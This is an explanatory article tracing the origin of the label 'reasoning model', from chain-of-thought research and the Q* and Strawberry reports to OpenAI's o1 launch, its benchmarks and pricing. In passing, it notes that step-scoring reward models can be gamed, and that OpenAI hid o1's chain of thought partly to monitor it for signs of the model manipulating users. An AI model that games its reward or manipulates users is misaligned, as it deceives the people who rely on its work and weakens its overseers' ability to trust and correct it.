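# OpenAI's o1 launch and the origin of the label "reasoning model"

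## What a reasoning model is, and what the words meant before o1

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The label is closely tied to OpenAI's release of o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. OpenAI called them reasoning models and set them apart from its existing GPT series. IBM's *What is a reasoning model?*, an explainer for general readers, credits the two releases with introducing the concept, but researchers had built most of the parts earlier, and the term was already in print.

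### Why written steps help

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Developers train the model by having it predict the next token across an enormous body of writing. *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (2025) gives the common caution that such models "do not reason in the human sense", so the "reasoning" in the label is best read as a description of what the model writes.

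*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows a model's output for the same arithmetic problem under two prompts. The problem asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Each prompt began with a solved example about tennis balls. When the example gave only its result, the model also gave only a result, 27, which is wrong. When the example showed its working, the model wrote out working too: 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. Once the model has written the 3, that number becomes part of the input for the next token, and only a one-step sum remains.

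Wei and colleagues, then at Google, called the written steps a chain of thought. The 2022 survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* notes that Nye and colleagues had already tried intermediate computations, mainly on programs, and called them "scratchpads".

Both the content of the steps and their placement before the answer seem to matter. To test whether the steps help only because more tokens mean more computation, Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots instead, with as many dots as the needed equation had characters. The model did about as well as when it answered directly. The same was true when it wrote the chain of thought after the answer, which counts against the idea that the steps merely help the model recall stored knowledge.

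*Why think step by step?* (2023) partly explains why writing out intermediate steps helps a model. Training text tends to cover small clusters of related things, so A may appear with B, and B with C, but A rarely appears with C. Writing down B lets the model connect A to C. In experiments with artificial data, intermediate steps helped only when the data had this local structure.

In 2022, the benefit appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Smaller models produced fluent but illogical steps and scored worse than they did without them. On one-step problems, writing out steps helped little or not at all.

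In May 2022, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the worked examples with a single sentence, "Let's think step by step". The procedure ran the model twice, first to continue from that sentence and then, with the resulting steps added to the prompt, to extract a final answer. With one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, adding the sentence raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a collection of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder collection. Eight worked examples still did better (93.0% and 48.7%), and the sentence brought no gain on commonsense questions. The "reasoners" of the title are ordinary language models that still had to be prompted to write out the steps.

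### From asking for steps to training for them

With a reasoning model nobody has to ask, because training has already made the steps the default. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes the usual form of the output in recent models: a stretch of reasoning between two special markers, then the answer. (OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from its users.)

To train a model to produce good steps, developers need a way to tell them from bad ones. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to mark each step of a model's solutions to difficult mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. They collected 800,000 marks across 75,000 solutions and used them to train a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's work. The reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies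 the estimates to score the whole solution, so a ten-step solution with every step at 0.95 scores only about 0.60.

Lightman and colleagues call this process supervision. The alternative, outcome supervision, trains the reward model only on whether the final answer is right, so a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning gets full credit. To compare the two, they generated many solutions to each problem and kept the one that each reward model ranked highest. On recent school and competition exams, with 100 solutions per problem, the process-supervised reward model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the outcome-supervised one and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models were trained on different data, so the gap between them may partly reflect that difference, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment with matched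 data. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found little difference between the methods on grade-school mathematics.

*Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024*, a blog essay from June 2026, reports that many people regard the OpenAI paper as o1's technical predecessor. But Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. They called that training "a natural next step" and left it for later. It is hard for outsiders to establish whether OpenAI took exactly that step with o1 because, according to IBM, the developers of the first reasoning models kept their training methods secret.

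The step left for later is reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries something, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Here the behaviour is the chain of thought. The model writes several chains for one problem, each chain is scored, and training makes the better ones more likely.

Academic groups had small versions of this running before o1. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Language Model Reasoning with Self-motivated Learning*, had a model write several chains per question, ranked those chains by whether they led to the correct answer, trained a reward model on the ranking, and then applied reinforcement learning. *Quiet-STaR* (2024) did without an answer key altogether. (Its name echoes the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR, a 2022 method that fine-tuned a model on its own successful chains.) The model writes short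 thoughts while working through ordinary text, and each thought earns the reward

$$r = \log p - \log \bar{p}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model, after writing this thought, assigns to the words that really come next, and $\bar{p}$ is the average of that probability over several alternative thoughts at the same place. If the average is 0.2 and one thought lifts the probability to 0.4, its reward is log 2, about 0.69. A thought that makes the prediction worse than average gets a negative reward.

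When a problem has a checkable answer, an automatic check of that answer can supply the score. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that this avoids a weakness of step-scoring reward models, which are also trained models and can be gamed in a way that an automatic check can't. But the check does not score individual steps.

Chains of thought also increase test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering rather than during training. Generating 100 solutions in order to keep one increases it too. The term predates o1. Lightman and colleagues compared reward models across "test-time compute budgets" in May 2023. In August 2024, according to *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024*, Snell and colleagues reported that extra test-time compute could let a model beat one 14 times larger. Written steps remain important for much stronger models. A 2026 paper by Woodruff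 and colleagues, listed in gwern.net's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, estimates that frontier models working without a chain of thought succeed half the time on problems about three minutes long.

### "Reasoning model" in print before September 2024

Artificial intelligence researchers put "model" and "reasoning" together decades ago, but "model" then often meant a description of how reasoning proceeds, whereas in the modern label the model does the reasoning. *A Process Model of Case-Based Reasoning in Problem Solving* (Kolodner, Simpson and Sycara, 1985) uses "model" in the older sense, though its title does not contain the exact phrase "reasoning model". Case-based reasoning means solving a new problem by recalling a similar old one and reusing what worked. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) gives the example of a physician who is reminded of a patient from two weeks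 earlier and reuses that patient's diagnosis and treatment.

That second sense was current in visual question answering, where a program answers questions about a picture. *Learning to Reason* (2017), whose title OpenAI nearly repeated in its o1 announcement, presented a system that assembles a different neural network for each question. Two years later, *Question Guided Modular Routing Networks for Visual Question Answering* (2019) used the phrase itself, referring to "explicit reasoning models like FiLM". FiLM is a neural network that answers questions about images. Researchers in this field usually judged whether a system could reason by its score on CLEVR, a dataset of complicated questions about pictures, and calling a system a reasoning model did not imply that it wrote out a chain of thought.

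By October 2022 the phrase had been applied to a language model. *Līla* (Mishra, Finlayson and colleagues, 2022) introduced Bhāskara, "a general-purpose mathematical reasoning model". It was a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a large collection of mathematics problems with Python programs serving as the chains of reasoning. Bhāskara averaged 0.480 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it wrote a program that a computer then ran to get the answer, and 0.252 when it answered directly. It was therefore trained to write out a method before any answer appeared, nearly two years before o1. But "mathematical reasoning" here names the model's task, as "translation" does in "translation model", and the phrase would fit just as well if Bhāskara had only ever given bare answers.

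A month later, *PINTO* (2022) used "reasoning LM" (language model) in nearly the reverse of today's sense. One model writes the rationale, and a second model, the "reasoning LM", reads it and answers.

The closest research use is from October 2023. Liu, Pasunuru and colleagues (2023), in *Crystal*, wrote of "neural reasoning models" in general and called their own system "a unified introspective reasoning model". Asked what comes from cows, with several options to choose from, Crystal first writes "Cows produce milk" and then picks "nutritious fluid". Reinforcement learning taught it which statements to write, with the reward

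$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(m_1) - \tanh(m_0)\right]$$

Here $m_1$ is the margin by which the correct option outscores the best wrong one when the model is given the statement, and $m_0$ is the same margin without it. A statement that turns a clear error into a clear success scores close to +1, and one that does the reverse scores close to −1. Across three model sizes, Crystal scored 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points higher on the benchmarks it had trained on than models trained on the same data to answer directly.

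Crystal is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write something useful before answering, and Liu and colleagues called it a reasoning model. It misses one part of the definition, because it writes brief statements of fact rather than a long chain of thought. They built it for commonsense questions, which they contrasted with mathematics and logic, where chains of thought had worked best.

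The San Francisco startup Imbue used the two-word phrase a month before that. Its September 2023 announcement of a \$200 million funding round has a sentence beginning "In order to create reasoning models". The page shows an update date of June 2026, so the original wording needs outside support. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Imbue closes $200M funding round backed by Nvidia* (2023), published on 7 September, quotes other parts of the announcement. *Generative AI Startup Imbue Raises $200M for ‘Reasoning’ Models* (2023), published four days later, has the phrase in its headline, with quotation marks around "reasoning". McKay's undated report, *Imbue Raises $200 Million to Build Reasoning Models and Autonomous Agents*, uses the phrase without quotation marks.

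Imbue's use of the term overlaps with the later sense. Its models were very large language models, and it wanted techniques that "spend far more compute during inference time", the stage at which a model answers. This is also called test-time compute. However, the announcement puts more emphasis on choosing training data that would reinforce good reasoning, and it never mentions training a model to write a chain of thought. Imbue used "reasoning models" to mean models that are good at reasoning, however they achieve it, and specifically the ones it was building for its own software agents.

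### Three meanings of "coin"

OpenAI did not coin "reasoning model" in the sense of using the words first. The term appears in documents from 2019 to 2023, including at least one that applies it to language models.

It can also mean making the words the name of a class. Before o1, an author could combine "reasoning" and "model" as freely as "fast" and "car", and readers had to work out from the context whether the phrase meant an image network or a language model that writes programs. Readers can understand a class name without that context, and they can disagree about whether a given model belongs to the class. Evidence of this use would be a text that sorts models into reasoning models and others and indicates where the line falls.

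Or it can mean making the phrase common, in which case the evidence is that newspapers, rival companies and outside researchers use it without explaining it. OpenAI may not deserve all the credit for this, because journalists were writing about its unreleased work on reasoning for months before there was a product to name.

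## What the press reported about Q* and Strawberry before the launch

Between November 2023 and September 2024, journalists repeatedly wrote about an unreleased OpenAI technology, first called Q* (pronounced "Q star") and later Strawberry. Most of their information came from anonymous sources. By the week of the o1 launch, reports commonly described the technology using the word "reasoning", but the noun that followed it still varied.

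### Q* and the disputed letter

OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and he returned four days later. The next day, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) gave a partial explanation for the firing. Two people told Reuters that, before the firing, several staff researchers had written to the board warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. They listed the letter among several grievances, including a worry that OpenAI was commercialising advances before it understood the consequences. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the researchers said to have written it did not respond to requests for comment.

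Only one person told Reuters that Q*, given vast computing resources, could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of grade-school students, and that this had made researchers very optimistic. Reuters could not verify the claim. It explained the excitement by noting that a language model can answer the same question in many different ways when writing, but a mathematical problem has one right answer, so getting it right would imply "greater reasoning capabilities". Reuters used "reasoning" for an ability that success at mathematics might indicate, and called Q* itself a "model", an "algorithm" and a "discovery".

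The level of the mathematics can't explain the alarm by itself. Six months earlier, Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had published results on much harder competition problems. If Q* was a breakthrough, it was probably because of how it reached its answers, which Reuters' source did not describe. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information, a technology news site that had published its own account the same evening, instead emphasised that Q* solved problems "it hadn't seen before". She also quoted a sceptic, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who responded to a screenshot of Microsoft's OpenAI-powered Bing denying that Australia exists with sarcastic congratulations on the breakthrough.

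OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters, but one of the agency's sources said that the company had then acknowledged both Q* and the letter in an internal message from Mira Murati, a senior executive. OpenAI disputed this in The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023), where a spokesperson said that Murati had told employees what the media reports were about but "did not comment on the accuracy of the information". A person familiar with the matter also told The Verge that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the firing.

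That was one anonymous source against two. A week later, The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) cited two people familiar with the board's thinking, who denied that a letter had arrived and doubted that anyone had written one. One of them may have been The Verge's source, so these may not be three separate denials. Both people were well placed to know what the board had received, but less so to know what researchers had drafted.

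The story also changed as it spread. The Indian broadcaster NDTV carried a version of the Reuters article that called the letter and the algorithm "a catalyst that caused the board to oust Altman", while the version quoted above calls them only "key developments" before the ouster. Hetzner (2023), in the Fortune article *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, wrote that both sources said the letter had told directors about the grade-school mathematics. Reuters attributed the account of the mathematics to one person, and neither of its sources specified the safety concerns in the letter.

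Altman came closest to confirming Q*. When Alex Heath of The Verge asked him about it after his return, he called it an "unfortunate leak" and declined to say more. The Decoder, a news site about AI, took this as indirect confirmation, reasoning that Altman could easily have dismissed an invented story. The remark does seem to indirectly confirm that a project existed, but it doesn't show what Q* could do and has no bearing on the letter.

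Later evidence mostly concerns why the board fired Altman. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the board's decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or "the pace of development". OpenAI had an interest in that finding, but people who took part in the firing have since given similar accounts under oath. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever* (2025), the company's former chief scientist confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and that he thought they should dismiss him. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that, at the May 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's dismissal for at least a year before the vote, so his doubts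 began long before the Q* reports.

Helen Toner, another director who voted for the firing, testified that there was "no one single cause". She cited concerns about Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). According to Fortune (2025), Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI*, which draws on interviews with about 90 current and former employees, also puts concerns about transparency at the centre.

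All this makes it unlikely that a letter about Q* was a main cause of the firing. It is still unclear whether some researchers wrote one, and the only evidence that they did is what two sources told Reuters.

### "Reasoning" as an ability, and "Reasoners" as a level

In the first half of 2024, OpenAI's executives talked openly about reasoning as an ability their models would gain. Altman said early in the year that the most important progress in AI would be "around reasoning ability". In April, the Financial Times reported that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, had said the next version of GPT would show progress on hard problems such as reasoning.

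Unlike the Q* reports, this statement came from a named executive speaking for the company. The executive presented better reasoning as an improvement to the GPT series, so Financial Times readers that spring had no reason to expect a separate line of models with its own name.

On 11 July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had created a five-level scale to track its progress towards artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most valuable work better than people. The first level was "Chatbots", which can hold a conversation, and the second was "Reasoners", which can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. The next three were "Agents", which can act on a user's behalf; "Innovators", which can help to invent things; and "Organizations", which can do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI had told its staff that it was at the first level and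 close to the second.

"Reasoners" is a better candidate for the origin of the category than anything in the Q* reports, because it names a class of systems. But a model reaches that level by solving problems well enough, even if it answers instantly with no chain of thought. The later label "reasoning model" depends on how a model arrives at an answer, so it can apply to a model that writes out its working but solves problems too poorly to count as a Reasoner.

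At the staff meeting where it presented the scale, OpenAI also demonstrated a research project. According to Bloomberg, the company said the project had new human-like reasoning skills. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the meeting took place but gave no details.

### Strawberry and the Self-Taught Reasoner

Reuters published *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* a few days after that meeting. The article was better supported than the one on Q*, because Reuters had seen a copy of an internal OpenAI document in May and had spoken to a person familiar with the project. The document described what OpenAI wanted Strawberry to do but not how it worked, and the source said few people knew that even inside the company. Reuters could not determine whether Strawberry was the project in the staff demonstration.

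OpenAI also wanted its models to plan ahead, browse the web on their own and carry out what it called "deep research". It was training and testing them on a dataset of the same name, for tasks that require a long series of actions. Two other sources said they had seen demonstrations earlier in the year that OpenAI staff told them were of Q*. In these demonstrations, the system answered "tricky science and math questions" that commercial models could not. If they were right, Q* could by then do much more than grade-school arithmetic.

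When asked about these details, an OpenAI spokesperson did not address Strawberry directly, but said the industry shared a belief that AI systems "will improve in reasoning over time". The article used the terms "reasoning technology", "reasoning capabilities" and "Strawberry models". It also stated that the project was "formerly known as Q*", without attributing this to a specific source.

One source told Reuters that Strawberry involved a specialised form of post-training. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after it first learns to predict text, such as adjusting it with examples of good and bad answers. A source with knowledge of the matter also said that Strawberry resembled STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a method from Stanford.

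STaR starts with an ordinary language model, a large set of questions with known answers, and a few worked examples. It then runs in a loop:

1. The model reads the worked examples and writes a chain of thought and an answer for every question.
2. A program compares the answers with the known ones and keeps the chains that ended correctly.
3. For each question that the model got wrong, the program supplies the correct answer as a hint and has the model write a chain leading to it. If the model then arrives at that answer, the program keeps the new chain too.
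4. The developers fine-tune the original model on all the chains they have kept, leaving out the hints.
5. The fine-tuned model goes back to the first step and tries the questions again.

Suppose there are 1,000 questions and the model solves 300 unaided. With hints, it produces usable chains of reasoning for another 200, which gives the developers 500 chains to train on. People wrote only the few examples at the start. After training, the model might solve 450 questions unaided, including some harder than any it had solved before, and the chains for those 450 go into the next round of training. Without the hints, the model would learn only from questions it could already answer.

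Like outcome supervision, the loop checks only the final answer, so some badly reasoned chains go into the training data. Hints make this worse, since a model given the answer can write a plausible justification for it.

Noah Goodman, one of STaR's creators, told Reuters that in theory such a method could take language models beyond human-level intelligence, which he found "both exciting and terrifying". Goodman had no connection with OpenAI and did not know about Strawberry, so he was giving an opinion about STaR. The comparison between Strawberry and STaR is fairly weak evidence of how Strawberry worked, because it came from one person, who spoke only of similarities, and because several research groups were training models on their own successful chains of reasoning by mid-2024. It does suggest that Strawberry was a way of training a model to reason in writing, which later became the defining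 feature of reasoning models.

### From research project to separate product

On 27 August 2024, Erin Woo, Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati of The Information reported that OpenAI was trying to launch Strawberry as part of a chatbot, possibly ChatGPT, as early as that autumn. Their sources were two people who had been involved in the work. They wrote that Strawberry could solve mathematical problems it had not seen before, an ability the site had attributed to Q* nine months earlier, and that OpenAI had also trained it on programming problems. The headline called it "'Strawberry' Reasoning AI", and the first sentence called it "a new artificial intelligence product".

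In a column the same day for The Information, Palazzolo called Strawberry a "technical breakthrough" and reported, citing a person with direct knowledge, that OpenAI had demonstrated it to American national security officials. The company was also using Strawberry to develop Orion, its next flagship language model. At this point, Strawberry could become a product in its own right or a way to improve the next large model. The second would have been close to what Lightcap had promised in April.

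The Information's next report, on 10 September, pointed to a separate product. Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release 'Strawberry' for ChatGPT in two weeks, Information reports* (2024) attributes the report to two people who had tested the model. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s most advanced AI model Strawberry to launch earlier than planned* (2024) gives the fullest summary. Strawberry would be part of ChatGPT but separate from its other models, and users might choose it from a list. It would usually take 10 to 20 seconds to respond, and its pricing would include a limit on messages per hour. It would handle only text at first, whereas GPT-4o could also take images. Some testers complained that it was slow on simple questions and that the better answers did not always justify the wait.

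These details suggest a practical reason for a separate name. A model that is slower, and worse value on easy questions, is hard to present as simply the next GPT. Users need to know when to choose it, and they could tell from the word "reasoning" what the extra seconds were for. This is an inference from the reported product plans; the sources did not discuss how OpenAI would name the model.

SiliconANGLE also repeated the old story about the firing, this time as established fact. It said that Strawberry, "then known simply as 'Q'", had turned out to be one of the main reasons for Altman's removal. The article did not mention any of the denials from November 2023.

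That week, the press came very close to the later label "reasoning model". The Information's opening sentence, as Ben's Bites' *Sources* reproduces it, calls Strawberry "OpenAI's reasoning-focused artificial intelligence", and Reuters used nearly the same phrase. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's "GPT-4 is the dumbest model any of you will ever…"* uses "'reasoning' AI model". The quotation marks around "reasoning", which also appear in the 2023 headline about Imbue, suggest that readers were not yet expected to accept the word as a plain description. None of these headlines and opening passages contains the exact phrase "reasoning model", and all of them describe a single OpenAI project rather than a class that could include other companies' models.

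### The links between Q*, Strawberry and o1

The link between Strawberry and o1 is secure. On the day of the launch, Metz (2024) reported for Bloomberg in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* that "Strawberry" was OpenAI's internal name for the new model. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, then said publicly that "we just chose a random word". He said it was a coincidence that the name matched a popular test in which chatbots miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", which many people had assumed was its source.

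The link between Q* and Strawberry still depends on anonymous sources. Reuters and The Information both reported it without hedging, and both described a system notable for solving unfamiliar math problems. But the two outlets may have shared sources, and a project's method can change completely while its staff and aim stay the same. Q* was probably an early stage of the work that became o1, but the 2023 claims about Q*'s abilities and dangers are not evidence about the model OpenAI released.

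## The launch of 12 September 2024 and how the press reported it

OpenAI announced o1 in two posts, one for customers and one for technical readers. The first, *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview* (OpenAI, 2024), used "reasoning model" or its plural three times. It compared "the reasoning model" with GPT-4o on a mathematics exam, described o1-mini as "a faster, cheaper reasoning model", and near the end called the release an early preview of "these reasoning models". A copy of the post dated the next day has a fourth use in the strapline it keeps as its title, *A new series of reasoning models for solving hard problems* (OpenAI, 2024).

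The technical post, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), uses the phrase only once, in the section on safety, where OpenAI reports that putting its rules for model behaviour into "the chain of thought of a reasoning model" is an effective way to teach them. The opening sentence introduces o1 as "a new large language model", a term absent from the customer post, which uses "AI models" instead. The customer post therefore presented o1 as the first of a new class of models, while the technical post placed it in a class its readers already knew.

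Neither post defines a reasoning model. The technical post comes close, because its first two sentences mention reinforcement learning and a long chain of thought before the answer, which are the main parts of a definition. But OpenAI presents these as facts about o1, and doesn't say that another company's model would need them to count as a reasoning model. The customer post implies that reasoning models are a class, since "a faster, cheaper reasoning model" only makes sense if there can be several, and the contrast with GPT-4o implies that GPT-4o isn't one.

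### Why OpenAI started a new series

OpenAI explained the "1" in the customer post, saying that o1 represented "a new level of AI capability" for complex reasoning tasks and that the company was therefore "resetting the counter back to 1". Neither post explains the "o".

Just before this, OpenAI conceded that GPT-4o would be more capable "for many common cases" in the near term, since o1 could not yet browse the web or accept files and images. In documentation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in his launch-day blog post, *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024), OpenAI told developers that GPT-4o would "continue to be the right choice" for applications that needed image inputs, consistently fast responses, or function calling, which lets a model use other software. OpenAI had also asked people to choose between anonymised answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o.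 They preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural-language tasks.

OpenAI also promised to keep releasing GPT models alongside the o1 series, and Axios' *OpenAI releases "Strawberry" model with better reasoning* reported that o1 would "co-exist" with GPT-4o, not replace it. ChatGPT's paying users had to pick the new models from a menu. OpenAI said it was working on having ChatGPT choose the right model for each prompt, so it already regarded at least the manual choice as temporary.

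OpenAI's results also gave a technical reason to treat o1 as something new. OpenAI plotted the model's accuracy on a mathematics exam against the computation spent on reinforcement learning and the computation spent while answering (test-time compute). Accuracy rose smoothly with both, but the compute axes were logarithmic, so each further gain required multiplying the computation. Still, OpenAI could improve a model's answers by letting it work for longer, without first training a bigger one. OpenAI added that the limits on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those on pretraining, the next-word training behind the GPT series.

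Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Wired that o1 was "the new paradigm in these models". DailyAI's *OpenAI debuts the “o1” series, pushing the boundaries of AI reasoning* (2024) reproduces the remark. Altman also spoke of a new paradigm that day. Both had a product to promote, but the test-time curve gives the phrase some meaning.

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's head of research, told The Verge, "I think we're terrible at naming, traditionally," and said he hoped o1 was a first step towards "newer, more sane names". The investor and writer M.G. Siegler, who quoted McGrew in *OpenAI Reasons ‘o1’ is a Better Name than ‘Strawberry’*, was unconvinced. Siegler found the ChatGPT menu more confusing than before and imagined users telling each other to pick "o1" for one job and "4o" for another.

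### The trademark filings

OpenAI had chosen the name well before the launch. In November 2024 TechCrunch reported that the company had applied for the trademark in Jamaica in May, according to a summary by the news aggregator Best of AI. The Canadian Intellectual Property Office's *OpenAI o1* entry confirms this, showing that OpenAI's Canadian application claims priority from a Jamaican one dated 31 May 2024. Under international trademark rules, a company that applies in one country has six months to apply in others and keep the first date. OpenAI filed its American application on 26 November, according to Gleanmark's *OPENAI O1 Trademark*, and its Canadian one a day later, shortly before the six months ended.

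So OpenAI had the name "o1" by the end of May, about six weeks before the press reported on the "Reasoners" level and on Strawberry. The filings cover software for language, speech, images and code, but their long description never mentions reasoning, so they don't help to date the label "reasoning model".

OpenAI's American application is listed as abandoned, and the company withdrew the Canadian one on 29 October 2025. It had earlier failed to register "GPT", which was judged too generic, and "reasoning model" is if anything more generic, so rivals had little reason to fear using it. Trademark law soon frustrated McGrew's hope for saner names as well. The Decoder's *OpenAI's next reasoning model skips 'o2' to avoid O2 trademark clash* explains that the model after o1 became o3 because a British telecommunications company already had the name O2.

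### 13% against 83%

The best-known figures from the launch come from the customer post. On "a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad", OpenAI wrote, GPT-4o solved 13% of the problems and "the reasoning model scored 83%". The exam was the AIME, a 15-question test for strong American high-school students, which the technical post describes more exactly as a qualifier for the national olympiad. That post also has the full results for the 2024 exams:

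| Model | One answer per problem | Majority vote over 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview (released that day) | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 (not yet released) | 74.4% | 83.3% |

In a majority vote, the model answers the same problem 64 times and the most common answer counts as its answer. Both headline figures come from this method. A person using ChatGPT normally gets one answer, so the first column is closer to what a user would see. And the 83% belongs to a model that nobody outside OpenAI and its testers could use yet. (The text of the technical post gives GPT-4o a third score, 12%, which matches neither column.)

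OpenAI disclosed this in the customer post, which attributes the results to "the next model update" two sentences before the exam result. But the sentence about the exam refers only to "the reasoning model", which could equally mean the model on sale, so the new label made the difference between the two models easier to miss.

Journalists missed that some of the results OpenAI cited belonged to a stronger model than o1-preview, the one it was releasing. Axios quoted OpenAI's claim that a model "performs similarly to PhD students" on science questions, but replaced "the next model update" with "the new model". The Financial Times reported that the o1 models would arrive in ChatGPT Plus that Thursday, then gave the stronger model's 83% score. A subscriber who read either article would have expected to get the stronger model. The claim that o1 reached the 89th percentile in programming contests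 was also about the stronger model, while o1-preview reached the 62nd.

Even so, the released model, o1-preview, solved almost five times as many problems on this exam as GPT-4o when each gave one answer per problem. The gain was smaller on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, where GPT-4o scored 88.0% and o1-preview 92.3%, though GPT-4o's score left little room for improvement. Because the gains were uneven, "reasoning" was a more informative name than a higher GPT number would have been.

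o1's gains were hard to notice in ordinary use. Jason Wei, who was first author on the 2022 chain-of-thought paper, had since joined OpenAI and worked on o1. In a comment that Willison quotes, Wei warned that strong exam results did not necessarily translate into "something that a user can feel". Even for someone working in science, he wrote, it was hard to find prompts where GPT-4o failed, o1 did well, and the person asking could grade the answer.

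### Hidden reasoning on the bill

In its API, the interface through which other software uses its models, OpenAI called the tokens in o1's chain of thought "reasoning tokens." Willison explains that OpenAI left them out of the response but counted and billed them as output.

The prices that Siegler quotes from The Verge were \$60 per million output tokens for o1-preview and \$15 for GPT-4o. If o1-preview writes 5,000 reasoning tokens and then a 500-token answer, the developer pays \$0.33 for all 5,500 tokens. A 500-token answer from GPT-4o costs \$0.0075. The o1-preview answer is 44 times as expensive because each token costs four times as much and there are eleven times as many. These token counts are illustrative and the totals leave out the cost of the prompt, but 5,000 reasoning tokens is well below the figure of around 25,000 that OpenAI suggested allowing for prompts that suited the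 new models. If a model used all 25,000 before the same 500-token answer, the total would be \$1.53.

To make room for the hidden text, OpenAI also raised the output limit from 16,384 tokens for GPT-4o to 32,768 for o1-preview and 65,536 for o1-mini.

This is probably the closest thing to a definition in the launch-day material. The posts treat "reasoning" as an ability, and people can dispute whether a program has it. But OpenAI can count reasoning tokens, and a developer who pays for a few thousand of them before each answer knows what distinguishes the model from GPT-4o, whatever they think of the word.

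Customers could not check what they were paying for, because OpenAI hid the model's chain of thought. The company wanted to monitor the chain, for example for signs that a model was manipulating a user. It argued that this would work only if the model could write its thoughts unaltered. OpenAI therefore could not train the chain to follow its policies, and it did not want to show users a chain without that training. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage", which Simon Willison, who builds software on language models, took to mean stopping rivals from training their own models on the text. ChatGPT instead showed a summary written by a model. Willison called the decision "a big step backwards" for transparency.

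### Headlines on launch day

Several news outlets put OpenAI's word "reasoning" in quotation marks or attributed the claim to the company. Reuters used quotation marks in its headline, *OpenAI launches new series of AI models with 'reasoning' abilities* (Paul and Tong, 2024), as did The Verge. Semafor put them around a longer phrase in *New OpenAI model ‘capable of reason’* (2024). CNN attributed the claim to OpenAI in its headline, *ChatGPT maker says its new AI model can reason and think* (Dmitracova), and the Financial Times opened its story by describing a product that OpenAI "claims is capable of reasoning".

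Bloomberg's story, as Fortune published it, used "human-like reasoning" in the headline without quotation marks or attribution. Later in the story, Metz wrote that Anthropic and Google had also touted "reasoning" skills, and put the word in quotation marks. Axios put "Strawberry" in quotation marks but not reasoning. The New York Times story, which the Deccan Herald republished, described a chatbot that "can reason" in the headline, while the text said that, according to OpenAI, it could "reason".

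These choices don't necessarily reflect house policy, since editors often write the headlines and an outlet that republishes a story may change them. But none of the headlines contains the phrase "reasoning model". They describe an ability, much as the Strawberry coverage had. The name of the class appears lower down, if at all. The Verge's first sentence describes a planned series of "reasoning" models, with quotation marks around the word, and DailyAI wrote of "new advanced reasoning models" without putting "reasoning" in quotation marks. Axios has the name only in a quotation from OpenAI.

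Journalists also had trouble explaining what was new. Metz described a model that considers "a number of related prompts" and summarises the best response, and linked this to chain-of-thought prompting. His description leaves out the training that sets o1 apart from that 2022 technique. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the Times more plainly that earlier models started to answer immediately, whereas this one could first think through the problem "in English".

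Willison described the training correctly, and in his title he called the new releases "chain-of-thought models". That name would have identified the same class of models by the text they produce, without anyone having to decide whether they reason.

### Objections to the word

When Willison chose that title, he was openly unhappy with OpenAI's term "reasoning", which he thought had no "robust definition in the context of LLMs". He used the term anyway because OpenAI had committed to it and it did "an adequate job" of conveying the problem the models were meant to solve.

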